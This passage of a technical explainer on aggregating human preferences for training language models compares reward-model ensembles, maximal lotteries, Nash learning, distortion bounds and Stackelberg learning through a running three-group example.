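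In the running example, an ensemble of three reward models would be perfectly calibrated if each model ranked the answers as one of the groups does and had that group's weight (40%, 35% or 25%). Unlike a single set of scores, this ensemble reproduces all three majorities exactly. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model. The system can show the policies' answers side by side, combine them into one statement, or use the policy that best matches a user's stated preferences. It can also pick a policy at random according to the weights, which in this example gives the proportional policy.

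A small ensemble can be fairly accurate. If we could copy the preferences of n randomly chosen annotators into n equally weighted reward models, the expected squared error in the predicted share for each pair would be at most 1/(4n), so 25 models would be enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. But Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable even for one prompt, unless P = NP. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each one to correct the remaining error and then readjusting all the weights.

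They tested this on four data sets with several judgements of each pair. The judgements came from human annotators in three of the data sets and from model-based scores in the fourth. The reward models started from Llama-3-8B, a small language model. The benchmark was the lowest error that any single reward model could achieve if it had to favour one answer completely in each pair. Ensembles of two to four models had lower error than this benchmark on prompts outside the training data, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

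That benchmark is fairly easy to beat. If opinion splits 63% to 37%, a model that must vote entirely for one side is wrong by at least 37 percentage points. The experiment shows that a few reward models can capture some of the division of opinion, and the researchers also checked that these models ranked 100 candidate answers to the same prompt differently. But they did not train a policy on each reward model or ask people to choose among the results, so the experiment does not test the answers that users would receive.

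Calibration also cannot distinguish between populations with identical pairwise comparisons. An ensemble that copies the second of the two earlier populations is perfectly calibrated to both. It consists of two reward models, one of which scores response 1 highest and the other response 3. A system that showed each model's top-scoring response would therefore omit response 2, even when serving the first population, a third of whom rank it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest asking annotators to rank larger sets of answers or pick the best of several.

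### Obstacles to using several answers

Cai and Zheng's game also requires richer data, because its payoffs depend on how often people prefer one response to all of k others, and pairwise preference probabilities do not determine this.

Training is also less well understood than for ordinary Nash learning. When k is greater than 1, self-play in the game of k + 1 players is not guaranteed to converge in general. Cai and Zheng prove that the average of all the policies from training approaches the k/(k+1) guarantee, but that average is as impractical here as in ordinary Nash learning. They also give a two-player version in which one player draws k answers and the other draws one. A single sequence of policies can serve both players, and with a suitable algorithm the latest policy provably converges to a solution with the same guarantee. The proof does not establish how many updates this takes,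 and Cai and Zheng have not yet tested either version on a language model.

A well-chosen set of answers helps only if someone picks the right one. Users may not want to read five long replies to every question, so a developer could train another model to predict each user's choice, but that model's mistakes would reduce the benefit. If the model picked at random, drawing k answers would be no better than drawing one.

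*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that users in a dialogue normally see one reply at a time, each depending on what they have just said, rather than a set of responses. Offering a choice at every turn would be tiresome. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues add that for highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than a range of views.

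Some uses allow only one answer, as when a model must either carry out a request or decline it. A policy designed to give several answers can then be a poor choice. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the k/(k+1) guarantee still wins at least j/(k+1) of the time when the user sees only j of the k answers. For a policy designed to give nine answers, the guarantee falls from 90% to 10% when the user sees only one, whereas Nash learning guarantees 50% with one answer.

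## Reasons to randomise and reasons to settle on one answer

If a user will see only one answer and majority preferences form a cycle, the developer must choose between a lottery and a fixed answer. Supporters of the lottery argue that no other rule meets certain consistency requirements, and that it has the best proven guarantee of average benefit. Most objections concern what happens after the draw, when a user has one answer and most people would have preferred another.

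### Merging groups and adding copies

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* starts from two requirements. *Population-consistency* means that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together should choose it too. *Composition-consistency* applies when everybody ranks variants of one option next to each other, such as two wordings of answer A. Adding a variant must not change the probabilities of the other options, and the variants must divide their total probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

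Under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both. The original proof described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it to electorates with a definite number of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because the margins in a merged population are weighted averages of the margins in its two parts. No option beats a maximal lottery on average, and if no option beats the lottery in either part, none can beat it in the whole. This argument only works if the payoff is the margin itself. Cubing every margin gives a rule that satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency, because the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes. In the running example, cubed margins would give A 78% of the time, B 5%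 and C 17%. Population-consistency is therefore a reason to prefer the maximal lottery's 50%, 20% and 30% to other mixtures.

Rules that always settle on one answer also run into trouble when populations are merged. Suppose such a rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and picks A in the running example. Add a second population of the same size, in which 51% rank A over C over B and 49% rank C over A over B. A is the Condorcet winner in the second population, so the rule picks A in both. But in the merged population, C beats A with 54.5% and B with 62.5%, so the rule has to switch to C. Similar constructions work against a rule that picks B or C in the running example. The lottery avoids the problem because it does not choose A outright in the first population, so the two populations start with different outcomes.

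The Borda rule satisfies population-consistency, but adding copies of an option can change the winner, as when four wordings of A made C the winner. Brandl and Brandt prove that every non-probabilistic rule fails at least one of the two tests, even if the test for copies requires only that they not change the other options' probabilities.

Population-consistency has little bearing on mixed lotteries in practice, because two pools of annotators will rarely produce exactly the same one. But two pools could easily agree on a single answer, and a developer would find it awkward to explain why combining them changed it. Resistance to copies matters more for language models, which produce paraphrases all the time.

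That resistance covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer answer x to answer y, so the lottery always gives x. Someone then adds y′, a rewording of y, and 50.1% prefer y′ to x, while 50.1% prefer y to y′. The three texts now form a cycle with equal majorities, and the lottery gives each a third of the time. The message that y and y′ share now appears two thirds of the time, when before it never appeared. This requires a very close contest. In the running example the majorities are wide, so near-copies of A would still have a combined probability of about 50%.

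### What the axioms assume about lotteries

A second argument for maximal lotteries comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required that unanimous preferences prevail, and that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, allow lotteries as outcomes and no longer require collective preferences to be transitive. Exactly one rule that treats everybody equally then satisfies Arrow's conditions, and it ranks the maximal lotteries highest.

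The theorem assumes that, if two lotteries are each drawn once, people prefer the lottery more likely to give the better result, regardless of how much better it is. In the running example, the group that ranks A over B over C must then prefer the lottery to a policy that always gives B, because the lottery gives A 50% of the time and C only 30%. Somebody who finds B nearly as good as A, and C useless, might reasonably disagree. Comparing lotteries this way can even give a single person cyclic preferences.

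The usual alternative is to assume that people maximise expected utility, which takes account of how much better one result is than another. Arrow's impossibility then largely holds again. A rule that treats everybody equally can satisfy the conditions only if each person just sorts the options into good and bad, in which case the rule is approval voting. Brandl and Brandt defend their own assumption by citing experiments in which people systematically violate expected utility theory.

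The choice matters in the running example. Suppose everybody maximises expected utility and assigns a value of 1 to their first choice and 0 to their last. The table shows how many people would vote for the lottery against each fixed policy, depending on how much they value their second choice.

| Value of second choice | Lottery over always A | Lottery over always B | Lottery over always C |
|---|---|---|---|
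| 0.1 | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 25% | 40% |

The lottery beats every fixed answer if second choices are nearly worthless, but loses to every fixed answer if they are nearly as good as first choices. The claim that no policy beats the lottery holds for comparisons between individual answers, which annotators provide, but may not hold for a vote between policies.

### Guarantees of average benefit

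A different defence of the lottery does use expected utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much benefit users can lose because training data contain only comparisons. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

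The analysis assumes that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer x to y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))). The temperature parameter β (unrelated to the β in Kim and colleagues' rule) measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons give little information about how much people care. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of people value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Comparisons between a and any other answer split almost exactly evenly, because the minority chooses a nearly every time, while the majority's preference is so weak that its choices are noisy. Yet a's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many other answers, a method that has one comparison from each person can't identify a.

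For a method with one comparison per person, the lowest distortion that anyone could guarantee with any number of answers is

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning achieves this. Write U for average utility. Because the curve σ lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, any two policies satisfy

P(π over π′) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(π) − (σ(β) − ½) · U(π′).

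Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives U(π′)/U(π) ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) = D.

Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, twice that of Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper limit of D² for RLHF. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved a limit of 2D, which is lower when β is large. Using whichever limit is lower gives:

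| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The KL penalty widens the gap. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy at least as close to the reference policy, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve an answer c that the reference policy almost never gives. The penalty makes c nearly unreachable, which effectively leaves only a and b, but their scores depend almost entirely on how each fares against c. A tiny minority that loves b gives it a slightly better record against c, so RLHF picks b even though a has a far higher average utility. The example needs a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment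 Revisited* found only moderate losses without one.

Only part of Nash learning's advantage comes from randomising. Alipour and Goyal study deterministic rules that use only majority margins rounded to some fixed precision. For large β, the distortion of any such rule is at least about 0.625β, compared with 0.5β for the lottery. Their proof uses three populations with the same cycle of rounded margins, so a deterministic rule picks the same answer in all three, and in one of them that answer has a very low average utility. Nobody yet knows the lowest distortion that a deterministic rule can achieve, so settling on one answer might increase distortion only slightly. Randomising does not guarantee low distortion. Random dictatorship, which gives exactly proportional answers, has a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of possible answers.

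These worst-case results depend on noise in people's choices. As β grows, people choose more consistently and the guarantee weakens, until in the limit it guarantees nothing. The running example is that limit, because everybody in it holds a firm ranking. Alipour and Goyal also note that distortion compares utilities by their ratio, although people choose according to the difference. An answer that everyone values at 0.02 counts as twice as good as one that everyone values at 0.01, but hardly anyone would notice the difference.

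The lottery is a hedge against not knowing people's utilities, so a developer who knew them would have no reason to randomise on these grounds. A lottery's average utility is a weighted average of the average utilities of its answers, so it cannot exceed that of the best answer. In the running example, if second choices are worth 0.9, always giving B has an average utility of 0.71, against 0.62 for the lottery. If they are worth 0.1, always giving A has an average utility of 0.43, against 0.38 for the lottery.

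Better data would reduce the need for that hedge. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. How long annotators take to choose also gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

### After the draw

In the running example, a majority prefers another answer to whichever one the lottery draws. That majority is 60% if the lottery draws A, 65% if it draws B and 75% if it draws C, which averages 65.5% when weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Always giving A keeps the figure at 60%, so by this measure the lottery leaves more people, on average, preferring a particular alternative. The lottery has an advantage only before the draw, when someone proposing a rival answer doesn't know which answer it has to beat.

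Two users who ask the same question would get different answers 62% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues object that such randomness is undesirable in applications that need consistent or decisive answers. A developer could reduce the problem by drawing once per user and keeping the result, so that no user gets contradictory answers to a repeated question. Different users would still get different advice for no reason that anyone could explain.

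The failure of monotonicity is also hard to explain to the people affected, as in the earlier example where A's probability rose because some people ranked A lower. Maximal lotteries do have a weaker property, that ranking A lower against B can never raise A's probability relative to B's. In that example, the ratio between the two stayed at 2.5 to 1, and A's probability rose only because C's fell. Borda and the two other deterministic rules described next are fully monotonic.

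### Choosing one answer from a cycle

A deterministic rule has to overrule at least one majority in the running example, and the main rules differ on which. The Borda rule picks B. *Minimax* picks the answer whose worst defeat is narrowest, which is A. *Ranked pairs* accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts B over C (50 points) and A over B (30 points), then skips C over A (20 points), which gives the ranking A, B, C.

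The argument for Borda is that every comparison should count. B's large majority over C is evidence of broad acceptability, and minimax does not use it. Alipour and Goyal mention a recent result by the economist Eric Maskin, who showed that Borda is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's independence condition together with some other natural requirements. The drawback is that the choice between A and B depends on whether C is available.

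Minimax picks the answer that is closest to being a Condorcet winner. A would become one if just over 10% of people changed their minds about A and C, while B would need more than 15% to change and C more than 25%. But minimax can also pick an answer that loses to every other answer, as it does in the earlier example where three answers form an even cycle and a fourth loses to each of them by 51% to 49%.

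Ranked pairs avoids that mistake and always chooses from the top cycle. It makes most sense if majorities are evidence about which answer is really better, because the narrowest majority is then the most likely to be wrong. Brandl and Brandt list it among the rules that both pick Condorcet winners and resist exact copies. It violates population-consistency, as the earlier example of two merged populations shows.

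Another approach is to set aside the symmetric part of the cycle, which consists of 25% of the population from each of the three groups. These people form an even cycle, so together they favour no answer over the others. The remaining 25% of the population splits into 15% who rank A over B over C and 10% who rank B over C over A. A majority of this remainder, 60%, put A first, but B has the higher Borda score among them because nobody ranks B last and 40% rank A last. Borda therefore differs from the other two rules in how it weighs a majority against a compromise, and this difference would remain even without a cycle.

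A lottery is easiest to defend when all three groups are the same size, because choosing any single answer is then arbitrary. In the running example, the groups are fairly unequal in size, and A is arguably the best single answer.

### Stackelberg learning

Stackelberg learning from human feedback, which Pásztor and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model towards settling on one answer without fitting a score to each response. It changes the preference game so that the players move in turn. The *leader* gives an answer, and the *follower* sees it and tries to produce one that people will prefer to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

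In the running example, without penalties, the follower's best replies are C to A, A to B, and B to C. The leader can expect to win 40% of the time with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always gives A. Randomising would not help, because the follower sees the actual answer before replying. In general, the leader's solution is the minimax answer. When three groups form a cycle like this one, the minimax answer is always the largest group's favourite.

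For the same population, RLHF gives B, Nash learning mixes all three answers, and Stackelberg learning gives A. RLHF may give a different answer if some comparisons are missing, whereas the Nash and Stackelberg results do not depend on which pairs appear in the data, provided the preference model is accurate. If the groups are equal in size, any mixture of the answers is optimal for the Stackelberg leader.

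The follower can also give a dissatisfied user further answers, each a reply to the one before. In the running example these would be A, C and B, so 65% of people would see their favourite within two answers and everybody would within three. With independent draws from the lottery, the figures would be 55% within two answers and 69% within three. However, the follower's answers depend on the population's majority preferences and not on the user's own, so somebody who ranks A over B over C and asks for an improvement on A would get C, their least favourite.

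Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. They estimated preferences from HelpSteer2, 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. One network served as both leader and follower. As the follower, it received the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. They compared the method with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a form of RLHF. The table shows how often the preference model favoured the row's answer over the column's.

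| | Original model | RLOO | Nash-MD | Stackelberg leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59% | – | 39% | 39% |
| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – | 50% |
| Stackelberg leader | 73% | 61% | 50% | – |
| Stackelberg follower | 80% | 66% | 59% | 61% |

The follower also improved other models' answers. Its revisions beat the original RLOO answers 67% of the time and the original Nash-MD answers 60% of the time. Nash-MD did not improve its own answers when asked to revise them, winning 49% of the time against the originals, so the follower's training for revision seems to matter.

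The tie between the leader and Nash-MD is less informative, because different policies can also tie. In the running example, the lottery ties with a policy that always gives A. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that several answers may be about equally good, in which case the two solutions can coincide, but the tie isn't evidence that they do.

A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. The same model trained with DPO scored 33%. On a separate test of following precise instructions, accuracy fell from 67% to 62% for the follower but rose to 72% for the leader. As with several Nash methods, the convergence guarantee covers only the average of the policies from training, not the latest one.

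### Which prompts suit a lottery

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* suggests that people's willingness to accept a lottery depends partly on how much randomness it involves and partly on how often they face it. Choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial, but colleagues might welcome a lottery for deciding where to have lunch each day, as might listeners of an internet radio station for choosing the next song. Over many draws, everybody gets their way some of the time, and a cautious person has less reason to prefer a guaranteed outcome.

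A language model falls between these cases. The developer sees millions of draws, so the lottery's probabilities become the shares of users who get each answer. But a user who asks whether to change careers may ask only once, and so bears the risk of a single draw.

The case for randomising is strongest for questions of taste and creative work. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that, in the cycle of favourite colours, naming each colour equally often would be better aligned than always naming one that is no better than the others. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that drawing from several policies can counteract trained models' tendency to recycle a few high-scoring responses. A user who gets their second-favourite poem loses little, and giving different users different poems is an advantage.

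On factual questions, disagreement usually means that somebody is mistaken. Nash learning does no harm if most annotators recognise the correct answer, because that answer is then the Condorcet winner. On a hard question, however, annotators' errors may form a cycle. A lottery would then guarantee that some users get a wrong answer, so it would be better to check the facts or at least to discount the narrowest majority, as ranked pairs does. Xiao, Li and colleagues made the same distinction when they limited their matching policy to questions of opinion or preference.

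Randomising is even riskier when the model must decide whether to carry out a dangerous request. If it refuses 90% of the time, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Nearly all the protection comes from refusing consistently, so a policy that randomises between refusing and complying in effect complies for anyone persistent enough.

Nash learning applies the same objective to every prompt. A developer who wants lotteries for poems but not for medical facts or dangerous requests therefore has to sort the prompts first, then train or sample differently for each kind. Lowering the temperature on prompts that call for one answer would be a crude way to do this, because greedy decoding can produce an answer when most people would prefer a different one.
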